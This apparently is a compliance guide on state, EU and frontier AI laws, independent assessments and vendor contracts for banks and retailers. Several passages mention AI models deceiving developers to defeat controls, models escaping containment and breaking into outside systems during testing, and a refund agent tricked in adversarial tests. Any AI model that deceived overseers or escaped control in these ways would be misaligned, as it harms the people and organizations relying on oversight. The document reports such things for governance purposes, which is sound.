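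Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 1119 on 10 September, the day after Lehane endorsed it. The law is named after Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in 2025 after interacting with ChatGPT. Xinhua's *California tightens child safety rules for social media, AI chatbots* (2026) reports that it requires child-safety risk assessments, independent audits, parental controls and crisis protocols. By default, a child may use the chatbot for one hour at a stretch and two hours a day. California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after signing, but individual duties can start later, so an operator should check the enacted text for each date and penalty. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) analyzes a March version that would have let public prosecutors and harmed children sue.

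Other states have similar laws. Washington's and Oregon's take effect on 1 January 2027 and allow private lawsuits. Colorado's Chatbot Safety Act takes effect the same day. The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* lists duties to estimate users' ages, tell them they are talking to AI, and report annually on safeguards. Most of these laws exempt customer-service tools in some form. They probably don't cover the retailer's assistant if it only handles orders. But the exemptions vary, and the assistant might not qualify if the marketing team turns it into a chatty "design friend" for teenagers.

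Retailers should also check their pricing software. Since November 2025, New York has required businesses to disclose clearly when they use a personalized algorithm to set a price. Since October 2026, a Maryland law not listed in the table has prohibited food retailers and delivery services from varying prices according to a customer's personal data.

### Later duties in the European Union

The EU AI Act applies to a US company if it deploys AI in the EU or if people there use the output. Its main duties for companies that deploy AI concern high-risk systems, including those that select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. EU institutions reached a political agreement in May 2026 to delay these duties, which now start on 2 December 2027 for such uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI that is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device.

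When these duties start, a deployer will have to follow the system's instructions and assign trained people to oversee it. It must monitor the system's performance, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months. It must also tell people when a high-risk system is helping to make decisions about them, and employers must inform workers before using one on them. Banks that use these systems to assess creditworthiness must also analyze the effects on people's fundamental rights.

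The delay does not cover the act's prohibitions, which have applied since February 2025 and carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. They ban most uses of AI to infer employees' emotions at work. A US retailer with a call center in Ireland should therefore check any such software now, even though it has another year to prepare its hiring tool.

### Fine-tuning, reselling and hosting a model

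Each law draws its own line between developers and deployers, and a business that changes or supplies a model can cross it without noticing.

Fine-tuning a model means training it further on one's own data. Suppose a bank fine-tunes a general language model on old loan files to recommend whether to approve applicants. Colorado treats anyone who deliberately adapts a tool to consequential decisions as a developer, but exempts a business that does so only for internal use. The bank therefore has only a deployer's duties, unless it offers the tool to another lender.

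But fine-tuning also takes away some of the bank's protection. Colorado's law stops treating the original company as the developer once an unrelated customer has changed the tool's intended use. The company then owes the bank no documentation and is not liable for discrimination that results from a use it did not intend. The bank must still work out and provide an explanation for every refusal itself.

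The EU would be stricter with the same bank. A business that changes a general system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes on the duties of a "provider", the EU's term for a developer. Those duties include technical documentation and a formal check that the system meets the act's requirements. Separate duties for makers of general-purpose models normally apply only if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model, which very few banks would do.

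A company that resells another company's product under its own brand often has more duties than it expects. In Colorado, anyone who sells or licenses a decision-making tool is a developer, even if another company wrote all the code. The August draft calls a business that builds such a tool into its own product a "midstream developer" and would require it to collect the original developer's documentation and pass it to customers. In the EU, a company that puts its own name on a high-risk system normally becomes its provider.

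Definitions of an operator are less consistent for companion chatbots. The California Assembly's *SB 1119* analysis defines an operator as whoever makes the chatbot platform available to users in the state. A toy company that puts its brand on a licensed chatbot would almost certainly qualify. Colorado's August draft refers to an operator that "develops and offers" a service, so the same company would have a better argument that the duties fall on its supplier. Relying on that argument would be unwise for a children's product.

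A bank that screens loans with an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download, is a deployer under Colorado law even if it runs the model on its own servers, just as it would be if it rented the model. In practice, though, the bank may have no vendor to ask for documents. Colorado requires developers to document a tool only if they marketed, configured or licensed it for consequential decisions, and the publisher of a general open-weight model usually has not. In the EU, a bank that builds its own credit-scoring system around the model is likely to be the provider of that system.

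Colorado exempts the maker of a component that someone else builds into a decision-making tool without the maker's knowledge. A cloud company that hosts the model for others as a general service probably qualifies for this exemption, but it would lose it if it advertised the model for screening tenants.

These distinctions matter less when somebody sues over harm. California's AB 316 bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously, and Utah has a similar rule. The retailer could not defend against a claim by arguing that its refund agent acted autonomously, whatever the retailer's role under the other laws.

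### Building to the strictest standard

Bhagwat Swaroop, chief executive of the software company Sonatype, recommended in TechTarget's *Developers facing a patchwork of competing AI safety regulations* (2026) that businesses handle the many overlapping laws with a single compliance program. He recalled that when every state passed its own law on data breaches, companies took the toughest one as their benchmark and paid for controls that would satisfy all the others, rather than set up a separate program for each. He expected companies to do the same with AI laws.

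The article is mainly about developers, but its comparison with data breach laws is also useful for deployers. Breach laws all require companies to do roughly the same thing, which is to tell people that their data was exposed. The deadlines and details differ, so a company that meets the shortest deadline and includes the most detail complies almost everywhere. Several AI duties work the same way; for example, giving people in Texas an explanation that satisfies Colorado law would do no harm.

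The method has limits for Colorado and California, because neither state's rules are stricter on every point. A retailer that hires in both would have to combine the stricter parts of each.

| Question | Colorado | California | One program for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which businesses? | Any size | Larger ones | Include every subsidiary |
| What must the AI do? | Influence the decision | Replace human judgment | Colorado's test |
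| What notice comes first? | A short public notice | A detailed notice | California's notice |
| When does the person get an explanation? | Within 30 days of a bad result | On request | Within 30 days, with California's details on request |
| What can the person do? | Ask for correction and human review | Opt out or appeal | Correction and a human appeal |

One well-run appeal process could largely meet the requirements in the last row for both states, because California accepts an appeal in place of an opt-out. That process is worth building first because it needs trained staff, and a business can't hire and train them in the last week of December.

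The combined program can cost much more than meeting only the legal requirements. Suppose the retailer rejects 20,000 applicants a year, 1,500 of them in Colorado, and each explanation costs $5 to prepare. Sending explanations only in Colorado would cost $7,500 a year, while sending them to everyone would cost $100,000, and most would go to people in states that do not require them. A single process is simpler to run and audit, so a company with most of its applicants in regulated states may still prefer it. A company with one small office in Denver should probably limit the extra steps to that office.

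CCIA (2026) argued in its comments to Colorado that the state's low threshold would leave businesses complying with different rules in different states, since California regulates only tools that replace or substantially replace human decisions. It wanted Colorado to presume that general-purpose tools fall outside the law when a person keeps full authority over the decision. CCIA represents companies that sell such tools, but it is right that a recruiter's involvement has very different legal effects in the two states. The retailer should not assume that involving a person solves the problem in both.

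Applying one place's strictest standard everywhere can break the law elsewhere. Colorado's three-year rule for keeping records would be a bad global standard because EU data-protection law requires businesses to delete personal data they no longer need. A retailer that kept every French applicant's file for three years could break EU law. The retailer should set retention periods by location and use the same software to apply them.

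Swaroop argued that a mix of state laws is manageable if they aim for the same outcomes, but becomes costly when they require conflicting technical measures. The article's examples, such as the emergency shutdown controls that California is exploring, mostly concern developers. A deployer would be affected if its vendor offered different versions of a model in different states. No such split was in force in December 2026, so deployers had reason to avoid tying a system to one state's technical settings, but not yet to buy two systems.

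### Laws that may change or disappear

Complying with the strictest standard is also risky because legislators may repeal it. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* says that employers who prepared for Colorado's 2024 law no longer need the impact assessments and risk-management programs it called for. Employers who waited avoided the expense of preparing them. This is the best evidence against the general advice to act early, although a company that also operates in California can reuse much of its impact assessment for California's risk assessment.

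Political pressure helped bring about that change. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) links the repeal to wider concern about overregulation, including the Trump administration's efforts to preempt state laws. xAI, the developer of Grok, also sued Colorado on 9 April 2026. Two weeks later, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's Algorithmic Discrimination Law* (2026), the Justice Department moved to join the case, arguing that the 2024 law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. The National Law Review described this as the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's December 2025 order.

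The court never ruled on that argument. xAI and Colorado agreed to pause enforcement, and a magistrate judge approved the pause on 27 April. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reports that the order gave xAI 28 days to file again after final rules or a replacement law. The replacement law is probably harder to attack on equal-protection grounds, because it drops the duty of care and requires notices and human review. A challenge on other grounds, such as free speech, is still possible.

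The December 2025 order tells federal agencies to challenge state laws and withhold funding, but only a court or Congress can relieve the retailer of its duties in Colorado. Alston & Bird note that the order makes exceptions for children's safety, data center construction and government procurement of AI. California's chatbot rules for children are therefore safer from federal challenge than Colorado's hiring rules. Preemption does not apply to the FTC's powers or federal discrimination law, because both are federal.

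This suggests the retailer can budget for its list of AI tools, its test records and its human appeals as permanent costs, because it would need them to answer a federal discrimination claim even if Colorado's law no longer applied. It should make the state-specific parts easy to replace. A Colorado notice can be a template on the application page that one person can remove in an afternoon, and the thirty-day deadline can be a setting in the hiring software that applies only to Colorado applicants.

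A retailer should not remove either of them just because a preemption bill looks likely to pass. Until a court suspends Colorado's statute or Congress preempts it, a retailer that stops sending explanations is breaking the law.

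## What AI developers must disclose and who checks it

The state laws on frontier AI bind developers, but anyone can read some of the required documents for free. California, New York and Illinois each require the largest developers to publish a safety framework and a report on every new frontier model. A bank choosing an AI vendor can use both, but it can't see the incident reports, which go only to officials. Illinois will be the first of the three states to require an outside audit, starting in 2028.

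The documents also focus mostly on catastrophes, such as an AI system helping someone make a chemical weapon. A retailer usually wants to know about more ordinary risks, such as its AI refund agent paying the wrong people.

### Three laws built on one template

California's SB 53 came first, and New York and Illinois copied most of it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that Illinois's SB 315 closely follows the definitions and thresholds of SB 53 and of New York's amended RAISE Act. All three laws treat a model as a frontier model if its training took more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning by the developer. The main duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a frontier model developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

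| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Published safety framework | Yes | Yes | Yes, from 2028 |
| Public report on each new model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes, from 2028 |
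| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

The California deadline comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), and the New York one from the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The Illinois deadline comes from the Senate-passed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The law firms Latham & Watkins and Wilson Sonsini describe the signed act's two starting dates.

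The penalties are small for companies of this size. Even a $3 million penalty is 0.6% of revenue for a developer that barely meets the $500 million threshold. Only the state attorney general can seek penalties, as Morrison Foerster (2025) explains for California. New York and Illinois also rule out private lawsuits under their acts, so a bank misled by a developer's safety report would have to rely on its contract or on other law.

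A bank that fine-tunes a frontier model on its loan files would almost certainly not become a frontier developer, because it would use a tiny fraction of the computing power the definition requires. These laws also don't require the furniture retailer's software supplier, which builds on someone else's model, to give the retailer any safety documents. The retailer has to find out which model the assistant runs on and look for the documents on the model developer's website.

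### What anyone can read

A safety framework is a developer's written account of how it manages catastrophic risk. SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

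The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities the developer would consider dangerous, what safeguards it would then apply, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it uses outside assessors. The developer must review the framework every year and publish any material change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework in May, partly to meet SB 53. That framework covers cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

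The laws specify which subjects developers must address but leave most of the standards to them. Two developers can set different thresholds for danger, and both comply if each follows its own framework. Frameworks are therefore a poor basis for ranking vendors, but they give outsiders commitments to hold a developer to. In February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking its own safety commitments, and so possibly SB 53, when it released a new coding model. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported both sides. The group could make the accusation because the commitments were public. But California requires no outside audit, so a customer who read about the dispute had no independent finding to consult.

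The second public document is the transparency report, which a developer must publish by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must state the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must add summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. The law doesn't set a minimum for outside involvement, so a developer could report that it used no outside evaluators.

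The restrictions on use are probably the most valuable part of a developer's report for an ordinary buyer. If the report rules out using the model for credit decisions, a lender needs to know that before it builds a loan tool on the model. However, the developer decides, in its own framework, how much a model must change before it needs a new report, so a lender may be running an updated model that no report describes.

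Developers may also redact these documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must say what kind of material they removed and why. Published reports are somewhat more reliable than marketing copy because all three laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

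### What only officials see

These laws give customers no right to see incident reports, even when an incident badly affects the model they use. The news site CalMatters (2025) explains that the contents of California's reports are not available through public records requests. The state will share them with legislators and the governor, possibly with redactions. New York and Illinois also exempt the reports from their public records laws.

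| Document | Who can read it |
|---|---|
| Safety framework and changes to it | Anyone |
| Transparency report on each new model | Anyone |
| Illinois audit report, from 2028 | Anyone, with redactions |
| Reports of critical safety incidents | State officials |
| Summaries of risks from the developer's internal use of its models | State officials |
| Yearly state summary of incidents, without names | Governor and legislators |

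The yearly summaries start in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Even if a bank obtained one, it might learn that a model had deceived its developer but not which model.

Officials will not hear about every serious incident either. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, neither July's break-in at Hugging Face nor the similar escapes that Anthropic and Meta disclosed within days triggered SB 53.

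The reason is how the law defines a "critical safety incident." Three of the four kinds require either a death or injury, or harm from one of the catastrophic risks described above. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to defeat the developer's controls, but only outside tests designed to provoke such deception, and only if the deception materially raises catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody and costs far less than $1 billion usually fits none of the four. New York's definition and the one the Illinois Senate passed are the same, so their shorter deadlines would probably have made no difference in July.

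### The notice OpenAI wants developers to give

In August, OpenAI responded to this gap by asking California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation. In September, Lehane repeated one part of that request in the call for federal rules. Developers would have to promptly notify an organization in writing if a model still in development or evaluation broke into the organization's systems and materially accessed or damaged what was there.

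If a model under test broke into a bank's servers and copied customer files, the bank would get a notice. That would be an improvement, because the victim of a break-in needs to know quickly what was taken.

Suppose instead that the same model breaks into a software company, and the bank already uses an earlier version of it to sort customer complaints. OpenAI's proposed rule would require the developer to notify the software company but not the bank, because the model didn't enter the bank's systems. The rule also wouldn't require the developer to tell the bank if the model went wrong after release, for example by sending one customer's details to another. Data-breach laws or the bank's contract might require somebody to do so. If a model escaped the developer's controls during a test without reaching anyone else's systems, there would be no affected party to notify.

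Lehane did not define "prompt" or "materially", so the developer would have some discretion over both. OpenAI also supports federal reporting of other serious incidents, but Lehane wrote that the company was still working out which ones to include. These reports might go only to the government, as the state reports do.

A short notice to customers, sent once a break-in is under control, would address two fair concerns about notifying more widely. The developer should call the victim first, and a detailed message to thousands of customers could help other attackers.

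### What counts as an independent assessment

In an independent assessment, a qualified body that the developer does not control examines a model or the developer's safety practices. California's SB 813 and the Illinois bill both let the developer pay for the assessment, but the amount cannot depend on the result. The developer cannot dictate the conclusions, but it can choose its assessor, and neither bill would stop it from hiring a more lenient one the following year.

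A bank that asks a vendor for an independent assessment of the model behind a loan assistant might instead receive a transparency report of the kind that SB 53 requires. The report is the developer's own account, even if it includes a paragraph on outside testing, because the developer chose what to test and how to describe the results.

The vendor might instead send a security certificate, such as one from an outside body confirming that the company manages information security according to ISO 27001, an international standard. The certificate is useful if the bank will send customer data to the vendor, but it doesn't cover whether the model gives dangerous answers or ignores its instructions.

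A third possibility is a compliance audit, which, like a financial audit, compares what a company did with what a rule or written policy required. Illinois's yearly audit is one example. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws, which relied on documents that developers wrote themselves.

Under the Senate's version of SB 315, neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The auditor sees unredacted documents, although the developer can restrict copying and note-taking or require the auditor to read them on its premises. The auditor then reports whether the developer has substantially complied, describes any material deviations and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer has 30 days after receiving the report to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

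Such an audit meets the definition of an independent assessment because it examines safety practices, but it shows only that the developer followed its own framework. If that framework sets a weak threshold for danger, the developer can pass the audit with a model that a stricter rival would not have released.

Most buyers probably have in mind a technical evaluation, in which outsiders test what the model can do and how it behaves. This produces new evidence, but only about the behavior the evaluators chose to test in the version they were given.

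Illinois's audits should also help buyers in other states, because developers will post the reports on their websites. George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center expects many frontier developers to follow the strictest common standard anyway. The Illinois Senate's text lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's, but only if the federal rule requires audits at least roughly as strict. That condition would no longer apply if Congress displaced the state law altogether.

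### How California will recognize assessors

SB 813, the broader of the two laws on AI assessors that Newsom signed in September, creates a state designation for organizations with proven skill in assessing AI risks, which it calls independent verification organizations. The enacted text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, sets out the process:

1. By 1 January 2028 the state's Government Operations Agency must write the application requirements, the criteria for designation and the procedures for suspending an organization. It has to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.
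2. An organization applies. It submits its qualifications and the benchmarks and methods it plans to use.
3. The agency considers whether the organization can assess risks competently, has staff with enough technical expertise, manages conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it examines.
4. A designated organization reports every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, and on changes in its funding or governance that affect its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation.

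The 2028 deadline applies to the rules, but SB 813 sets no date for the first designation. A buyer should not count on finding a designated organization before 2028, and it could easily take longer.

SB 813 doesn't require any developer to give an assessor access to a model. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, a release from the office of the senator who wrote the bill, calls the framework voluntary. An organization's designation as an assessor is not a state endorsement of the models it examines.

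The law could still matter to a business that is sued over its use of AI. If someone claims that the retailer's refund agent caused harm, an audit that followed a standard identified under SB 813 is relevant evidence, but it doesn't settle the case. An early draft gave developers much more protection. According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a court would have presumed that a developer had taken reasonable care if a state-approved body had certified its model, unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Legislators were right to drop this presumption, because a certificate for a general model provides too little information about any particular injury to justify it.

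AB 1405 regulates a narrower activity more strictly. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering with the same agency. Such an audit checks the internal controls a company needs to comply with state law. A consultant who tests whether customers can trick the retailer's agent into paying refunds would probably not have to register, because that test is unrelated to a legal requirement.

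The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars auditors from examining systems they helped design or operate. An auditor also can't assign anyone to the audit who worked for the client on the audited subject in the previous 12 months, and its staff can't look for a job with the client during the audit. Licensed accountants can meet these independence requirements by following their own professional standards.

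A public register will list each auditor's credentials and describe its procedures, but it will not contain the audit reports. These go to the client and must state the results, any deficiencies and the limits of the audit, including important evidence the auditor couldn't get. A bank that wants to read a vendor's report will have to ask the vendor for it, and the statement of limits is a good place to start.

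Lehane supported both bills but would prefer Congress to require technical assessments. He argues that a federal system could set consistent rules for assessors' qualifications, security and access to highly sensitive information. His point about access is the strongest, since an assessor who can't see how a developer trained and tested a model may miss the main problem. But OpenAI would be subject to whatever system Congress designed, so its preference isn't neutral.

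### Can a buyer require an assessment now?

Kornutick advised businesses to make independent assessment part of their procurement. The trade publication CIO Dive noted in September that businesses may already seek independent testing of AI. In May it quoted Dion Hinchcliffe, an analyst at The Futurum Group, as saying that large enterprises already favor vendors that can demonstrate disciplined testing before release. Hinchcliffe gave no figures, and the testing he described could be done by the vendors themselves.

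Any buyer can request an existing evaluation of the underlying model. A large bank may also be able to persuade a software vendor to have its product tested. Even a small retailer can hire someone to test its own use of the product, which requires much less help from the developer.

The retailer learns the most from the last option. Suppose a tester tries 50 times to trick the retailer's refund agent and succeeds 6 times. That 12% failure rate depends on the retailer's instructions to the agent, its refund limits and the software the agent can operate, so an evaluation of the general model could not have produced it.

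Findings about a model are still worth reading, though bad results are usually a better guide than good ones to how a business's own agent will behave. If evaluators find that a model often works around restrictions, the retailer has a reason to limit what its agent can do. If they find no such behavior, the agent may still fail because the retailer gave it a badly written refund policy. A finding that a model gives little help with biological weapons is good for the public but has almost no bearing on how the agent will handle refunds.

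The size of the harm matters too. If the retailer's agent paid out $40,000 in mistaken refunds, the store manager would have a serious problem, but the property-damage threshold in the state laws is $1 billion. A developer can therefore describe its catastrophic risks fully and honestly without mentioning a $40,000 failure.

Kornutick's advice is therefore sound if it means asking for assessments and reading them, and being more persistent where the use could do more harm. It would be a mistake to make an assessment a fixed condition of every purchase. A chatbot that gives opening hours, for example, doesn't need one. A bank that insisted on a state-designated assessor today would have no vendors to choose from. If it accepted any outside assessment instead, it might favor large developers that can afford to commission them, without learning whether the product suits its own purpose.

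### When the developer redacts the key evidence

A buyer will find even a competent assessment hard to use if the developer removes the evidence behind it. Suppose a developer lets a qualified outside evaluator use internal data to measure how fast its models are improving. The evaluator concludes that progress has sped up sharply, but the developer redacts most of the supporting evidence before publication because it could help competitors.

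The work is still an independent assessment because the evaluator is qualified and reached its own conclusions. If those conclusions contradict the developer's risk report, a customer learns something they would not have learned from that report.

The redactions would matter more if the developer had also withheld the evidence from the evaluator, which would then have had to guess. Here the evaluator saw the evidence and the public did not, so a bank reading the report has to trust the evaluator's judgment on the most important points. That may be reasonable, since few banks could interpret the raw data anyway. The weakness is that the developer chose what to remove. Its reason is plausible, but a reader can't tell whether a missing passage would have helped a competitor or just embarrassed the developer. Illinois's published audits will have the same weakness, although developers will have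 to describe what they removed and why.

The subject of such a report limits its usefulness to a buyer more than the redactions do. A bank can infer from a finding about the speed of progress that its vendor may replace models more often and that its own test results will go out of date sooner. But it couldn't learn how accurately the current model reads a loan application, even from an unredacted report.

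## Checking AI vendors and writing contracts with them

A bank or retailer has to get most of its evidence from its own vendor, because the public documents about a frontier model don't describe the products other companies build on it. Collecting that evidence is part of vendor due diligence, the checks a buyer makes on a supplier before signing and during the contract. For ordinary business software, these checks mostly concern security, such as who can see the buyer's data, how quickly the vendor fixes flaws and how often the service goes down.

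An AI product needs those checks too, but it can pass all of them and still give a wrong answer, such as promising a customer a refund that the retailer doesn't owe. The retailer therefore also has to ask how the product behaves. That behavior can change suddenly if the developer updates the model or the software company switches to a cheaper one. The retailer may not even know which developer or cloud company its vendor depends on.

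According to Polity's *Why your AI vendor contract is probably a liability* (2026), most procurement teams treat AI as a standard subscription. They look at uptime and the number of users but ignore leaks of confidential information, unlawful data processing and bias.

A business can also acquire AI without deciding to. Business Matters' *What SMEs Should Ask a Software Partner About AI in 2026* (2026) describes a finance director who learns from a new line in her payroll software's renewal pack that the product now includes AI features. The pack has no details about where the model runs or what data it can access. Payroll records are some of the most sensitive data a company holds, so a renewal like this deserves the same questions as a new purchase. Suppliers that don't sell AI can also cause problems by using it. Klokner's *The State of AI Governance in Third-Party Risk* (2026) mentions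 recent cases in which suppliers' unmanaged use of AI led to fabricated citations and exposed personal data.

### What to ask, and what a good answer contains

Willing (2026), in *OpenAI’s Push on Regulation Could Change How CX Teams Buy and Govern*, gave customer-service teams a short list of questions for model providers:

- How do you assess risk?
- Do you publish safety reports or system cards (a developer's account of how it tested a model and what it found)?
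- How do you monitor models during evaluation and after release?
- What counts as a reportable incident?
- What protects the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), the training environment and customer data?

The list is sensible, but Willing didn't say what a good answer would be, and a vendor can answer every question without committing to anything.

A good answer about risk assessment should include the harms the vendor looked for, the version it tested, who did the testing and what the vendor changed afterward. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework covers some of this for OpenAI's own models. But to learn whether a chatbot will follow the store's refund policy, the retailer needs the software company's test results, including the failures. "We ran 400 refund conversations in October and 9 went wrong, mostly on split orders" is a much better answer than "we follow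 industry best practice", even though it sounds worse.

The vendor's answer about safety reports is the easiest to check. The vendor should name the exact model its product uses and link to the developer's report on that version. The retailer can then confirm that the names match and read any restrictions on use. It's a bad sign if the vendor doesn't know which model it uses or doesn't want to say. If the product sends different requests to different models, the retailer needs a list of all of them.

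In a good answer on monitoring, the vendor explains what it records, who looks at the records and what would make them step in. A vendor can answer honestly and still be wrong if it doesn't know that its systems have failed. In November 2025 OpenAI left out a setting when it reorganized part of its developer platform, so some entries stopped reaching customers' audit logs, the records of activity in their accounts. An unrelated fault disrupted the monitoring that should have caught this, and OpenAI had no alert for a drop in the number of entries. It opened an incident in February 2026, after customers reported the problem.

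The bank can check for itself by doing something harmless in its account, such as adding a test user, and looking for the entry in the log. Repeating this every month takes a few minutes. Kfir Fleischer, a vice president at the company Dream, told Willing that the models that entered networks without authorization in this summer's break-ins were the ones with sophisticated supervision.

The buyer should ask the vendor for a written definition of an incident, a deadline for reporting one and the name of a person to call. The definition matters most because many vendors count only leaks of personal data, and a retailer, for example, would also want to know if its chatbot started inventing discounts. A vendor can support its answer by showing a notice it sent to customers after an earlier incident, with the names removed.

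The last question covers model weights and training environments. Stolen weights mainly hurt the developer, and possibly the public, but they can also hurt a buyer that has fine-tuned a model on its own data. A bank that fine-tuned a model on old loan files, for example, should ask who can copy that model. This summer's incidents began in training environments, but customers have almost no way to inspect them, so the developer's published framework is usually the best evidence available.

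A vendor's protection of customer data is easier to check. The buyer can ask for a SOC 2 report, in which an outside auditor examines the company's security controls, and for a summary of the latest penetration test, in which hired testers try to break in. Anthropic offers customers both on request in its *Data Processing Addendum* (2025).

The buyer should also ask how long each company keeps the buyer's data and who may read it. Anthropic has agreed to retain no data from some business customers. But its *Service Specific Terms* let it designate "Covered Models", for which it may keep and review what customers send and receive, regardless of any agreement on retention. A bank whose vendor says the developer keeps nothing should ask whether the product uses one of those models.

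### Turning the answers into obligations

A vendor's answer in a sales call or questionnaire is often unenforceable, because many contracts exclude anything outside the signed text. The simplest remedy is to attach the vendor's written answers to the contract, along with the vendor's promise that they are accurate and that it will report any changes.

The standard business terms of the two leading developers, Anthropic and OpenAI, show what a buyer gets without negotiating. Anthropic's terms are in its *Commercial Terms of Service* and data addendum. For OpenAI, the main document is the services agreement it published in May 2025. According to ConductAtlas, which tracks online terms, a newer version from January 2026 keeps the liability cap and the short period in which a customer can leave after a harmful update.

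| Term | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Notice of an incident | Within 48 hours, for breaches of personal data | "Without undue delay", for breaches of personal data |
| Notice of changes | 30 days for most new contract terms, with no promise about models | Notice of updates that materially reduce functionality |
| Evidence | Security audit reports, and a customer audit of data protection | A yearly security audit report, and a limited customer audit or a summary |
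| Training on customer data | Only if the customer opts in | Only if the customer agrees |
| New subcontractors that handle personal data | 15 days to object | 30 days to object, with a right to leave if talks fail |
| Usual limit on liability | 12 months' fees | 12 months' fees |
| Claims the developer will cover | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |

#### Notice of incidents and changes

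Anthropic's and OpenAI's incident clauses don't cover a model that misbehaves without exposing personal data. If an update made a model much easier to trick into paying refunds, neither Anthropic's 48-hour deadline nor OpenAI's (2025) promise to report data breaches without undue delay would apply.

OpenAI asks for more when it is the buyer. Its *Supplier Security Measures* (2025) require suppliers to report actual or suspected security incidents, including disruptions to their systems, within 48 hours. Suppliers must give advance notice of material changes that could affect security or availability, and identify their own critical suppliers on request. They must also let OpenAI inspect relevant records and facilities, and make reasonable efforts to complete its questionnaires.

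A developer with very many customers can't let each of them inspect its offices, so some of the difference is reasonable. The difference is harder to justify for notices, because one email can reach every customer. OpenAI's own list is a decent place to start for a bank that doesn't know what to ask for.

For an AI product, the bank should add a few events that a security clause leaves out. The vendor could promise to tell the bank within 48 hours of learning that the product has taken an unauthorized action, shown one customer's information to another, or begun to fail in a way likely to affect the bank's customers. The clause should apply even if the vendor learns of the problem from the developer.

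Contracts need a separate clause on changes to the model. Under OpenAI's terms, a customer notified of a harmful update has five business days to decide whether to leave, which is very little time to test a product, and must then give 30 days' notice. The customer can leave only if the update materially reduces functionality, and a chatbot that starts offering more generous refunds has arguably lost none. A retailer should ask its software company for notice of a model change, for example 14 days, so that it can repeat its tests, with an exception for urgent security fixes. It needs both a notice clause and a fallback plan in case it loses the model altogether.

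#### Evidence and data use

The audit rights in both sets of terms concern security and data protection. The addendum lets a customer pay for an audit of how Anthropic handles personal data, but not of how often a model ignores instructions. The retailer will do better to ask its software company for new test results each time the model changes, which costs little if the software company runs those tests anyway.

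Both developers' business terms are fairly strict on data use, so the software company between them and the retailer may be the greater risk. Blake (2026), in *AI Vendor Contracts Claim Broad Data Rights in 92%*, reports a March 2025 TermScout study in which 92% of AI vendor contracts claimed rights to use data beyond what the service needed. A vendor may never exercise a right it claims, so the figure doesn't show how many train models on customers' data. But once a model has learned from the data, nobody can reliably remove it, so a clause requiring deletion when the contract ends comes too late. Blake cites the law firm Ward and Smith, which recommends prohibiting training unless the customer expressly opts in, and this is the right default for a bank.

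#### Liability and indemnity

An indemnity is a promise to pay if an outsider makes a claim against the other party. Both developers offer one for claims that their services or a model's output infringe someone's intellectual property. Neither offers one for a shopper's claim over a false refund promise or an applicant's claim of discrimination.

Even the intellectual property indemnity has wide exceptions. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) exclude output that the customer modified and cases where the customer ignored OpenAI's safety features. Both companies also exclude claims that arise from combining their services with other companies' technology. Almost every commercial chatbot combines a model with other software, so a software company should ask its lawyer how much protection remains.

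OpenAI's May 2025 agreement requires customers to cover OpenAI for claims related to the applications they build. If a shopper sued OpenAI over something a retailer's chatbot said, the software company that built the chatbot could end up paying. OpenAI's current service terms also make customers responsible for supervising its agents and for what those agents do on their behalf, including purchases. Anthropic leaves customers to judge whether a model's output suits their use and whether it needs human review.

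Customers get even less protection when they use trial features. OpenAI gives no indemnity for them, and Anthropic limits its liability to $1,000 or the past year's fees, whichever is less. A retailer should therefore not run its refund agent on any feature the developer labels a beta.

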